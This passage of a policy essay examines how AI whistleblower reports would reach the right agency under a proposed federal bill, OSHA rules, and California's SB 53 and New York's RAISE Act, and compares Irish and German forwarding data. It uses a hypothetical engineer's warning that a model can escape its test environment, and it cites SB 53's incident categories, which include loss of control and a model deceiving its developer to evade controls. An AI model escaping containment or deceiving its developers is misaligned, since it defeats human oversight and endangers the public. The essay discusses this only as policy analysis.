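The sponsors seem to have copied a standard exception, and probably didn't intend to keep regulators uninformed. Sarbanes-Oxley, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, also replaces the aviation notice with notice to the person named and the employer. The money-laundering law that Congress passed in 2021, 31 U.S.C. 5323, uses almost the same words as the AI bill.

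They may also have overlooked the FAA's second role. The exception changes only the notice at the start of a case, and the bill otherwise borrows all of section 42121(b). Read literally, the bill would make the Secretary of Labor consult the FAA when an AI developer refused to reinstate an engineer. The FAA's penalty powers concern aviation, so the consultation would probably achieve nothing. Naming an AI agency for both the notice and the consultation would fix the mistake and give the developer's regulator a reason to follow the case until it ends.

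None of the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose would change the notice clause, and one would make the gap slightly larger. They want to protect outside evaluators who test a developer's models under a written agreement, and to let those evaluators go directly to a federal court when a complaint to the Department of Labor is not appropriate. They have good reason, since an evaluator may have no employment relationship with the developer, but the department would not receive these complaints and so could not pass them on.

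### What the Labor Department's rules add

OSHA has partly filled the same gap in other laws through its own rules. Under its *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2015), which apply to Sarbanes-Oxley cases, OSHA tells the employer about the allegations and the supporting evidence, removing personal details from the employer's copy where privacy law requires it. It then sends an unredacted copy to the worker and to the SEC, although the statute's notice clause does not mention the SEC.

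OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) do the same for FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. FinCEN also receives OSHA's findings. The Treasury can ask for every document in a case and submit its views to the judge without becoming a party. Under a similar rule for consumer finance cases, which FindLaw reproduces, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau receives an unredacted copy.

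| Law | Who must receive notice under the statute | Agency added by OSHA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety law | Employer and FAA | None needed |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Person named in the complaint and employer | SEC |
| Anti-money-laundering law | Each person named, including the employer | FinCEN |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Each person named, including the employer | No rule yet |

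The money-laundering rule is the best precedent for AI, because OSHA added notice to FinCEN under a clause nearly identical to the one in the AI bill. OSHA evidently reads such a clause as a list of those it must notify, not as a ban on notifying others. An AI company would find little support in the clause's wording, or in OSHA's practice under Sarbanes-Oxley, for arguing that Congress removed the agency notice on purpose and that OSHA may not put it back.

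OSHA could also issue a rule quickly, though it has sometimes been slow. It classed the Sarbanes-Oxley rule as one of agency procedure, practice and interpretation, which federal law exempts from the usual requirement to consult the public first. That rule took effect on the day OSHA published it. But Congress passed the money-laundering law on January 1, 2021, and OSHA did not publish its interim rule until January 14, 2025. An AI rule delayed that long would take effect several generations of models after the bill became law.

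A procedural rule is also easy to withdraw. A future administration that wanted lighter oversight of AI companies could stop OSHA from sending copies of reports to a regulator, with little public notice, and workers would have no statutory right to enforce. Congress should therefore put the requirement in the bill, even though OSHA could probably send the copies without it.

OSHA has a third tool, the information-sharing agreement, which sets out in writing what agencies pass to each other and how. Under a 2012 agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration, OSHA gives that agency copies of railroad workers' retaliation complaints and of its own findings. The railroad agency directs workers who allege retaliation to OSHA. The agencies also agreed to train each other's staff, so that an OSHA investigator looking into a dismissal might recognize a breach of railroad safety rules. A 2014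 agreement between OSHA and the agency that regulates trucking lets each send the other allegations that fall under the other's authority. Training would be at least as useful for AI cases, since few employment investigators would understand the significance of a failed containment test.

### Which agency should receive the copy

Choosing the recipient was easy under the other laws. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint has to involve fraud or a breach of SEC rules, so a copy goes to the SEC. Copies of money laundering complaints go to FinCEN. But the AI bill covers too many subjects for any one federal agency to handle.

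OSHA could send each complaint to whichever agency has power over its subject. OSHA's staff would then be sorting reports like an intake office, but without the training or legal powers of Ireland's Commissioner. They would also have nowhere obvious to send the engineer's warning that the model can leave its test environment.

Sending every warning to a fixed recipient, such as CAISI, would be simpler. CAISI already tests advanced models for the Commerce Department, so its staff could tell a serious technical warning from a misunderstanding. But it cannot make a developer fix anything, so it would have to involve other agencies when a warning proved sound. If Congress created an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, as three current proposals would, that regulator would be the better choice.

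The best rule would probably require OSHA to send every AI complaint to one named technical agency, which would involve other agencies as needed. OSHA would not have to judge what a complaint was about, and a complaint outside every agency's powers would still reach people who could understand it.

The bill also has no rule on confidentiality and would need one. Under the money-laundering law, the Treasury and the Justice Department can share information that might identify a whistleblower with other federal authorities and state regulators, which must then keep it confidential. AI complaints raise a further problem because they may explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. OSHA's Whistleblower Investigations Manual sets out how its investigators should treat business information that a company marks as confidential. A worker with a dangerous technical detail to report needs similar instructions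 before filing. The simplest instruction would be to leave the detail out of the complaint and give it directly to the technical agency.

### The complaints of Attaullah Baig

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, took his concerns to the SEC and OSHA. In a lawsuit filed in September 2025, he alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and that the company retaliated after he raised this and other security failings. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, disputes the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

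Baig brought the claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the 2015 rule entitled the SEC to a copy of his complaint to OSHA. The copy mattered less because Baig had already reported to the SEC himself, but SEC staff could still have learned from it that someone who had sent them information was now alleging that he had been punished for raising it.

The Federal Trade Commission arguably had the closest interest in users' data. Meta has been under a privacy order from the Commission since 2020, and Baig alleged that the company's practices broke it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley rule, however, the Commission gets no copy of the complaint. Which agency gets a copy depends on the law that protects the worker. A security engineer who wants Sarbanes-Oxley protection has to present a weakness in a computer system as a problem for shareholders, and the complaint then goes to the agency that protects shareholders.

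An engineer at a publicly traded AI developer would face the same difficulty today. The SEC would receive a copy of the retaliation complaint, including any details about an escaping model, but no technical agency would. If the developer were privately held and outside Sarbanes-Oxley, the engineer might have no federal complaint to file. The AI bill would give that engineer one for the first time, which makes the lack of a technical recipient a more serious problem.

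### A late warning, but sometimes the only one

Supporters of passing complaints on can point out that it takes very little extra work. OSHA already has to prepare a description of the allegations for the employer, so it would only have to send the same document to a regulator. The worker would not have to find the right regulator while also looking for a job. And because the employer already learns about the complaint, sending a copy to a regulator would not reveal the worker's identity to the company.

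The technical agency could also help OSHA decide the retaliation complaint. The worker must have reasonably believed what the report alleged. OSHA explains in the money-laundering rule that, under similar laws, this typically depends on what a reasonable person with the same training and experience would have believed. For an AI engineer, that person would be another AI engineer. An administrative law judge may never have dealt with a model evaluation, so a technical agency could explain what the results would have meant to someone in the engineer's position. The Treasury already has the right to assist judges in this way in money-laundering cases.

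Such help could also harm the worker. If the agency examined the model and concluded that it could not escape, the company would put that conclusion before the judge. The conclusion should not decide the case, because the law still protects a reasonable mistake, but a judge might find it hard to separate an engineer who was wrong from one who was unreasonable. This is the most serious risk of mixing the two processes. The bill could reduce it by stating that an agency's view of the danger does not settle whether the worker's belief was reasonable.

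Employers also have reasons to object. When OSHA decided to accept spoken complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Society of Corporate Secretaries and Governance Professionals argued that investigators who wrote down a worker's allegations would become advocates instead of neutral fact-finders. The Equal Employment Advisory Council, which represents employers, complained that OSHA's changes would give workers more information during an investigation and employers less. OSHA kept spoken complaints, partly because it thought their benefits to whistleblowers and the public outweighed the risk of disputes about what the worker had said.

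A company could make a similar complaint about a safety alert. If OSHA contacted the company's regulator before hearing the company's defense, the company might think OSHA had already taken the worker's side. It might also fear that a worker facing dismissal for poor performance would add a safety allegation to pressure the company to settle.

The first worry is a good reason to make the copy automatic. If OSHA sends one in every case, including those it expects to dismiss, sending it doesn't suggest that either side is right. An investigator who chose which complaints to forward would be much easier to accuse of bias. The second worry is harder to answer, but a worker who wants to threaten a company with its regulator can already write to the regulator directly. The receiving agency can also set aside a weak allegation without affecting the employment case.

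The better argument against relying on these copies is that they make poor warnings. A worker files after being punished, which may come weeks or months after the original report, and the aviation deadline then allows up to 90 days. By that time the company may have released the model. The complaint also has to show who knew about the worker's report, what they did next and how soon, so it may contain only a sentence or two about the model itself. If the worker complains by phone, an OSHA investigator writes the summary and can easily get a technical point wrong.

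Because of these weaknesses, a copied complaint cannot replace a report to a regulator, but it is still useful. Even a short, slightly garbled summary would tell a technical agency which company to ask about and which worker to call. Without the copy, the agency would learn nothing from an engineer who told only a supervisor.

### Deadlines for workers who complain to the wrong office

Regulators may not share information with OSHA as readily as OSHA shares it with them. A regulator that learns about a dismissal may not forward the worker's complaint, and the time for filing with OSHA continues to run.

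The Sarbanes-Oxley and money-laundering rules both let OSHA accept a late complaint if the worker filed it on time but mistakenly with another agency. This exception is narrow. OSHA cites *Xanthopoulos v. U.S. Department of Labor*, a 2021 case in which a federal appeals court upheld the department's refusal to extend the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

The mistake would be easier to make under the AI bill. The bill gives workers up to six years from the retaliation to sue in federal court, and Gitau and colleagues list six years as its time limit. But a worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the Department of Labor and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, so the aviation law's 90-day deadline would probably apply. OSHA reached the same conclusion about the money-laundering law, which has the same combination of deadlines.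 An engineer who read only the six-year limit could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim.

Congress could address both problems in one clause. It could require the department to send each AI complaint to a named technical agency, and require any agency that mistakenly receives an AI worker's retaliation complaint to forward it to the department with the original filing date preserved.

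## Should federal and state agencies have to exchange reports?

In the United States, duties specific to developers of the most capable AI models come mainly from state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). But a model that escapes its developer's control in one state is also a danger to people in others, and CAISI, which tests advanced models, is a federal office. A state may therefore have a worker's warning and the power to sue, while the people best able to judge the warning work for another government. Whether the state must share the warning depends on where the worker sends it and, in California, perhaps on whether the worker reports by phone.

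### California's two offices

SB 53 sends workers' reports and companies' reports to different offices. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees are those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's rules, such as a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

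Companies report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), whose *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for developers and the public. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
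- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force instead of OES. SB 53 does not require the police to tell OES.

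OES is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls "perhaps unusual". California's general whistleblower statute still protects employees who report a violation of law to any government agency, including OES. But an employee who tells OES about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

An earlier version of the bill assigned incident reports to the Attorney General, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under the final law, OES has the reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Large developers can be penalized for failing to report an incident. If an engineer alleges that a developer hid one, the Attorney General has to find out from OES whether the developer reported it.

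Under SB 53, either office "may" send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The two offices can therefore share reports with each other, but neither has to. Before sending anything, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

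This power does not mention the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that large developers must send OES, normally every three months. The assessments cover risk from using models internally, so the summaries could help the Attorney General check an engineer's warning about an unreleased model. But SB 53 does not expressly allow OES to share them, and OES must limit access to staff who need to know.

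The only required sharing is through yearly reports to the Legislature and the Governor, starting January 1, 2027. OES must summarize incidents, and the Attorney General must summarize reports from covered employees. Both must anonymize and aggregate the information, so lawmakers may be unable to tell whether a worker's warning and a company's incident report concern the same model.

### A hotline that must refer calls

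California's older hotline law is stricter. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires the Attorney General to run a whistleblower hotline and provides that the Attorney General "shall refer calls" to the appropriate government authority (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Callers can report violations of state or federal law, so that authority can presumably be a federal one. SB 53 lets covered employees use the hotline too, including to report catastrophic dangers that break no law.

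The hotline works like a no-wrong-door rule for a single office. It is weaker than the European Union's version because it has no deadline for referrals and no one has to tell the caller where the report went.

The two California laws treat a report differently depending on how the engineer submits it. An engineer who writes to the Attorney General depends on the office's discretion under SB 53, but one who calls the hotline can point to a duty to refer. The Attorney General might argue that the newer and more specific law prevails for AI reports. The engineer would have a good reply, because SB 53 expressly preserves duties under other laws. The harder problem is that if a danger falls outside every agency's powers, there may be no "appropriate" authority to receive the report.

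There is little evidence of how well the hotline works. *dropping a dime in california* (2010), a blog post on California corporate law, describes a call to the number that reached a recorded message. The message encouraged employees to notify an appropriate agency, directed retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner, and offered a staff member to anyone who needed to know where to report. It left callers to contact the agency themselves, although staff may have referred some calls afterwards. A workplace notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations now says that the Attorney General will refer the call. SB 53's yearly report could help show whether this happens, but the law does not require it to include the number of referrals.

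### New York's two offices

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report conduct that might violate state or federal law. Her office can enforce some federal statutes, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. A report of a federal hacking violation could therefore stay in her office instead of going to a federal agency.

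On November 17, New York Attorney General James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and the unit was still hiring at the time, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies will report incidents to a separate office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services.

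Early summaries of the RAISE Act can mislead because lawmakers repealed the first version and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower provision, so it does not ban retaliation or name a protected recipient for workers' reports. Workers have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law, which LawAI considers broader than California's because it covers contractors and serious dangers to even one person.

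Under the act, DIGIT may send companies' incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies. It must consider sending them to the attorney general but can decide not to. The act has no corresponding rule for a worker's report that reaches the attorney general first.

| | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Office for incident reports | OES | DIGIT |
| Usual deadline for developers | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
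| Passing reports to other agencies | Optional | Optional, but DIGIT must consider the attorney general |
| Developer follows an equivalent federal reporting rule instead | No copy to OES required | Copy to DIGIT at the same time |
| Yearly report to lawmakers | Incidents and covered employees' reports | Incidents, from 2028 |

California and New York can both let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. In California, this could leave OES without the reports. New York avoids this by making developers send DIGIT a copy of each critical safety incident report that the federal rule requires. This requirement comes closest to a compulsory exchange between federal and state agencies, but it binds the company rather than the agencies and does not cover workers' reports.

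### What the federal bill leaves out

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, does not cover violations of state AI law as such. If a developer broke its published safety framework, a worker might have clear evidence of a breach of SB 53 but no federal violation to report. S. 1792 would protect the worker only if the facts also showed a security lapse or a serious danger the company had failed to respond to.

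California law would protect an employee who reported that breach, but not a contractor. A contractor who tests models in California could report a clear violation of SB 53 and have no protection, because S. 1792 covers contractors but not reports about breaches of state law. LawAI suggests that some contractors who work full-time for one company could argue in court that they count as employees, but that is weak assurance for someone whose career is at risk.

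Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to violations of state laws on the development, deployment or use of AI, and adding state regulators and attorneys general as recipients. They point out that the whistleblower law for federal employees already covers violations of "any law", and that without the change the federal bill would protect less than some state laws. They accept that this would create doctrinal complications. For example, Labor Department investigators would have to judge whether a worker reasonably believed that a company had broken California law. That seems manageable, since investigators already judge workers' beliefs about laws that other agencies enforce.

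The federal bill also covers a broader range of dangers than SB 53. Gantt, a Harvard law student who prefers the federal bill, gives the example of a worker who discloses that some AI models can make users emotionally attached to them and contribute to psychotic episodes. That could be a substantial danger to public health without approaching SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, workers would have a legal reason to report lesser dangers to federal agencies and breaches of state AI law to state agencies, even when both concerned the same model.

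The amendment would let a worker tell both governments safely. It would not make either government tell the other.

### The engineer's report in California

The engineer in the worked case runs safety tests, so they would probably be a covered employee if employed in California. To be protected, they would need reasonable cause to believe that the escaping model posed a catastrophic risk. If that was in doubt, the managers' assurances might provide another basis for protection, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

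The company might not have to report the escape to OES. The escape exposed personal data but caused no death or injury, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer. New York's definition is nearly the same, so the engineer's report could be the only one that California or New York receives.

California's Attorney General could send the engineer's report to New York, where the company also does business. Otherwise, the engineer could write to New York directly, but at some legal risk. SB 53 protects reports to "the Attorney General" and federal authorities, but does not mention officials in other states. California's general statute covers only reports of legal violations, but it protects those made to "a government or law enforcement agency", which might include New York's attorney general. The safest first step would be to call California's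 hotline and ask for a referral to CAISI and New York. The engineer could also report directly to CAISI, because SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", whether or not it is a regulator.

### The case for compulsory exchange

In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan argue for national rules on the grounds that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". The same point supports sharing reports. A state regulator that learns of a dangerous model can protect people elsewhere only by acting against the developer or telling someone who can.

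Because the deadlines differ, a developer subject to both state laws might report an incident to New York after three days and to California after fifteen. If DIGIT had to tell OES about the incident, California could have up to 12 more days to respond.

Exchanging reports would also let agencies compare a company's account with a worker's, as the proposed US coordinator could have done. Without an exchange, DIGIT might have a developer's assurance that its safeguards work while California's Attorney General has an engineer's report that they failed.

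The technical obstacles are probably small. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial regulation platform as a secure channel between states. Opponents of a new duty could argue that this shows states can already cooperate voluntarily. But officials would still have to decide to use the channel, and an official with one puzzling report may not know that another state has the matching one.

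### The case against it

The US Constitution limits what Congress can require of states. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot compel state officers to run a federal program. It left open whether Congress can require states just to provide information, so a state could challenge a compulsory exchange. States cannot order federal agencies to share reports. A mutual duty would probably need both federal and state laws.

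State officials may also distrust the federal government's motives. In December 2025 a White House executive order called on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy of light regulation, according to ML Strategies, a consultancy. The department set up a task force to do so. If California had to send every AI report to the Justice Department, the state's files would go to lawyers instructed to challenge laws like the one under which workers filed the reports. Some workers might report to a state because they don't trust the federal government, or vice versa.

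Secrecy is another reason to be cautious about requiring agencies to exchange reports, as it is with any duty to forward them. Requiring agencies to send every report would also overload the recipients with weak ones.

These are good objections to exchanging every file automatically, but not to every form of exchange. Within a state, the attorney general and the incident office should have to share reports, because one cannot easily enforce the reporting rules without the other's records. Between governments, a short notice would be enough at first. It could name the company, the general subject and an official to contact, but leave out the worker's identity and the technical details. The receiving agency could then ask for more. Congress could require CAISI to send these notices to any state that agreed to send its own, without ordering states to take part.

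### If Congress overrides state law

All of this assumes that state AI laws survive. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that James led dozens of state attorneys general in urging Congress not to block them in late 2025. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted national standards instead of different rules in each of the 50 states.

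The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would override, or preempt, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper thinks these could include the California, New York and Illinois laws. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The newer FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so preemption on these terms is far from certain.

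The draft would not affect generally applicable state laws, so California's hotline, both states' general whistleblower statutes and the attorneys general's powers over fraud would probably survive. SB 53 is more vulnerable, and by its own terms it yields to federal preemption. A developer could argue that even its ban on retaliation is part of a law regulating AI development, though a court might treat that ban as ordinary employment law. If SB 53's safety duties were preempted, an engineer could still call the hotline, but breaking a safety framework would no longer violate California law, and the Attorney General would have less power to act on the call.

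Companies would report incidents to CAISI instead, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive those reports. This would give states some information back, but would not cover workers' reports. The federal reporting duties would expire after three years. If Congress renewed the preemption but let those duties lapse, developers might not have to report incidents to either level of government, and workers' reports would matter even more.

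## How often reports reach the wrong body, and what happens next

A forwarding duty or an intake office is worthwhile only if workers often choose the wrong body and forwarded reports reach someone who acts on them. Supporters of a published list tend to assume that most workers can find the right agency with decent guidance. Supporters of the other designs doubt this and assume that officials will choose better. Ireland and Germany have some of the most useful figures on both points because each has an office that forwards reports and counts them.

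### What the Irish and German offices count

The Irish figures below come from the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner (OPDC) and, for the first year, from IRN. The German figures come from a study of the federal reporting office by the Munich law professor Kölbel (2025), *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes*. Kölbel used the office's records up to February 2025, a sample of 272 reports and interviews with seven staff members.

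| | Ireland, 2023 | Ireland, 2025 | Germany, July 2023 to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 283 | 411 | 2,212 |
| Outside the office's remit | No count | No count | 543 |
| Forwarded | 267 | 383 | 298 to prosecutors and other authorities; 44 to employers |
| Kept or closed instead | 14 kept | 17 kept, 3 of them closed by year end | 807 closed |
| Returned by the recipient | 29 objections, 6 upheld | 43 objections, 14 upheld | No count |
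| Still undecided | 2 | 33 | 1,053 |
| Time to a decision | 14-day limit, with extensions | 14-day limit, extended for 72 reports | Median of 13 weeks in a sample |

In 2024 the Irish office received 262 reports, forwarded 249 and kept 9.

Ireland forwards about nine in ten reports, while Germany forwards to authorities about a quarter of the reports it has decided. These rates don't show that Irish workers send better reports, because the Irish office forwards reports without checking whether they have any substance. It says that a considerable number are really personal grievances. The German office first checks that the whistleblower law covers the report and that an investigator would have something to work with. The law didn't cover most of the 807 reports it closed. About a fifth of all reports had no connection with the sender's work and described something the sender had seen online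 or in their neighborhood. Since October 2024 the office has recorded obvious cases of this kind as requests for advice, so its later totals leave out reports that its earlier ones would have included.

A few persistent people also distort the Irish figures. Two of them sent 71 of the 283 reports in 2023, and three sent 66 in 2025.

The difference in speed has a similar explanation. German staff often discuss the risks of forwarding with the worker before they act, which takes time. They are also short of time, and Kölbel found that they often look closely at a report only when the three-month deadline for feedback approaches. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes had 11 full-time posts in early 2025 and received more than 1,400 reports in the first half of that year, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). Staff can give urgent reports priority, though they have seldom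 needed to. Without that priority, a warning about an AI model could easily wait until after the model's release.

### Whether workers find the right body

The nearest Irish measure of misdirected reports is the number that prescribed persons pass to the Commissioner, usually because the subject is outside their remit. They passed on 61 in 2025. Prescribed persons probably received 600 to 700 reports directly in 2023, judging by national totals in Irish Legal News' *Over 1,100 protected disclosures in 2023*. If the number was similar in 2025, they passed on very roughly one in ten. The true rate of misdirection could be higher, because prescribed persons can also send reports straight to each other.

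Reports that ministers forward do not help with this estimate, because ministers must forward reports even when their own department is the right recipient.

Many of the 61 may not have been workers' mistakes. HIQA, the health and social care inspectorate, sent 36 of them, including the report about an accommodation center, which it passed on only because HIQA's entry on the list was out of date. In 2023 the Commissioner received 11 reports about private residential care, including allegations of abuse and theft. Eight had gone to HIQA first, which was a sensible choice. But neither HIQA nor the national health service had specific responsibility for these homes, so guidance would not have helped those workers find the right body.

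In 2023 the Commissioner's office sent reports to prescribed persons 111 times and to other bodies 166 times, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *New Whistleblowing Authority Report Highlights Gaps*. The Commissioner normally has to try prescribed persons first, so in many of those 166 cases a worker who read the official list carefully would not have found the eventual recipient on it.

This is probably the best evidence against relying on a list alone. But workers who found the right regulator themselves had no reason to contact the Commissioner, so the cases that reach the office are unusually difficult.

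German workers seem to have little trouble choosing among the country's three federal reporting offices. The financial supervisor and the competition authority together passed only 29 reports to the general office in 18 months, although the financial supervisor alone has received well over 1,000 a year. But the choice is fairly easy, because two of the offices cover narrow, familiar subjects and the third takes almost everything else.

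People are less sure what the general office can do for them. It received 814 requests for advice in 2024 and more than 1,000 in the first half of 2025, although the change in recording accounts for part of the rise. Kölbel reports that callers often ask whether their case falls within the office's remit and what it could do. Staff knew something about what the worker had done before contacting the office in about 91 of the sampled cases, and in 35 of these the worker had already told another authority or outside body.

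In eight of the 272 sampled cases (3 percent), the conduct might have broken a rule but no public authority could punish it. A report about a dangerous but lawful AI model would belong in this small group.

### The Irish office's difficulties

In its first annual report, published in 2024, the Irish office complained that many workers and organizations wrongly expected the Commissioner to screen reports, supervise what recipients did with them or hear appeals. The office also complained about its deadlines and about the lack of a suitable prescribed person in some sectors, especially private care and private health.

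Two years later, OPDC wrote that many of these problems remained. Some workers still treat the office as an appeals body. A few have reported a recipient's failure to act as a new case of wrongdoing, and the office may send such a report back to the same recipient. Others believe that making a report gives them protection in advance, but a tribunal or court decides afterwards whether they qualified.

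The deadlines have not changed either. The office acknowledged reports on time throughout 2025 but extended the 14-day limit for choosing a recipient in 72 cases, partly because of the Christmas holidays. It cannot extend the seven days that recipients have to object, or its own 14 days to rule on an objection. Recipients have repeatedly told the office that seven days is too short, because they may have to read a long report with several allegations before they can tell whether they are the right body to handle it.

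There has been some progress on closing gaps in the law, most clearly in home care, but the office keeps finding new ones. In 2025 it found that no Irish body seemed to have the power to deal with bad governance in trade unions unless it amounted to a crime, whereas Northern Ireland has an official for this.

It is hard to judge whether the office has become better at choosing recipients. Recipients objected to about 11 percent of forwarded reports in both 2023 and 2025. The Commissioner upheld 21 percent of these objections in 2023 and 33 percent in 2025, which could mean that the office made more mistakes or that it became more willing to admit them. Even in 2025, the office reversed fewer than 4 percent of its referrals. That is a good result given the short deadlines, although the Commissioner rules on objections to the office's own choices.

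### What British yearly reports leave out

The United Kingdom has far more recipients than Ireland has intake offices, and could in principle produce much better figures. Since April 2017, prescribed persons have had to report each year on the disclosures they receive from workers, under *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2017). These reports typically run from April to March, as does the Bank of England's *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) regulations 2017*. The National Guardian's Office, which supports whistleblowing in the English health service, summarizes how many disclosures it received, how it responded and how they affected its work.

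Each body counts only disclosures within its remit, so readers cannot tell from these reports how often workers choose the wrong one. The reports can also overstate how much a body does, because a referral counts as "further action". A regulator that forwarded ten disclosures and investigated none could report further action on all ten.

Ireland's reporting form gives a better idea of where misdirected reports end up, and it would be easy to copy. Prescribed persons list the reports they received directly from workers separately from those transferred by another prescribed person or the Commissioner. In 2023, Meath County Council (2024) received none directly and one from the Commissioner. One report is too few to estimate how often reports are misdirected, but if every British regulator completed the same form, the results would show which regulators workers have trouble finding. Britain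 would also need to add a column for reports that a regulator transfers to another body.

### What AI insiders know about their channels

The Irish and German figures don't separate reports about AI from other reports, and most of the cases are quite unlike a warning about a dangerous model. German staff rated only 13 of the 272 sampled reports as highly important to anyone beyond the person reporting. Many reports concern working hours or data protection, where the competent authority is fairly obvious.

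There is little direct evidence on AI workers. AIWI's 2025 *Call on AI Companies* drew on interviews with current and former staff at leading AI companies, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures", and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Of the six companies AIWI examined, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy at the time.

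AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, and it was campaigning for companies to publish their policies, so these comments are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. They are also about channels inside companies. Someone who does not know their employer's procedure probably knows even less about which government agency handles model safety, but AIWI did not test this in the interviews. AIWI and Coventry University developed a survey of staff at six AI developers about disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up. It would be more useful here if it also included a question about which agency staff would approach.

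Workers often go to the government late. AIWI found that in six AI and technology cases where the whistleblower's name is public, all six whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside. By the time workers contact the government, they may be under pressure from their employer and have little time to compare regulators.

A larger study, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), reached a similar result. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone outside the organization, and at least 83 percent had gone outside by their last report. Beri and Baker drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US charity. They read interviews and press coverage for 90 to 180 minutes per case and filled in 58 fields on the person, the wrongdoing and the process. The cases date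 from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office include a body that advises people before they report. One reason is their general impression that whistleblowers were often too distressed to make good decisions. Another is that a breach of AI rules may be hard to recognize, for example when a worker has to judge whether an unreleased system will be high-risk. The advisers would guide workers through the process and help them decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

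This is sensible, and the demand for advice in Germany supports it. But the study did not compare people who received advice with people who did not, so it cannot show that advice leads to better reports. It has other limits too:

- The sample contains only people who succeeded in reporting, so it cannot show what stopped others.
- Famous cases probably differ from ordinary ones. Only 13 percent of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, whereas 58 percent of reports to the German office were anonymous.
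- Thirty cases are too few for precise percentages.
- Beri and Baker studied how to attract reports and deliberately left aside how agencies process them.

Doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged the whistleblower in 12 of the 17 cases with enough evidence to tell. If workers hear that agencies pass reports around without result, fewer workers may report.

### Whether anyone acts on a forwarded report

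An Irish dentist reported that a private practice was carrying out unnecessary procedures to increase its fees. The Commissioner sent the report to the Dental Council, which regulates dentists. The council objected that it could examine the conduct of named dentists but not the management of a practice. The Commissioner accepted this objection for the allegations about management but not for those about dentists' conduct. The case looks like a success in a table of transfers, but the council then refused to deal with any of the report, even after a reminder that the Commissioner's decision was final.

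Some recipients accept a report but can do little to investigate it. In 2025 the Commissioner decided to send allegations of poor management at a public body to the chair of its audit committee, because senior managers were among the accused. The chair asked not to receive them, having no staff and no liability insurance. The Commissioner could find nobody better and sent them anyway, and the chair accepted. Whistleblowing Monitor notes that other recipients close reports on technical grounds, for example because they do not meet the legal definition of a protected disclosure.

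Irish public bodies judged that 734 of the 1,162 reports made in 2023 needed follow-up, and sent 161 for further proceedings. These national totals combine internal reports, direct reports to regulators and reports made through the Commissioner, so they don't show whether forwarded reports do worse than the rest.

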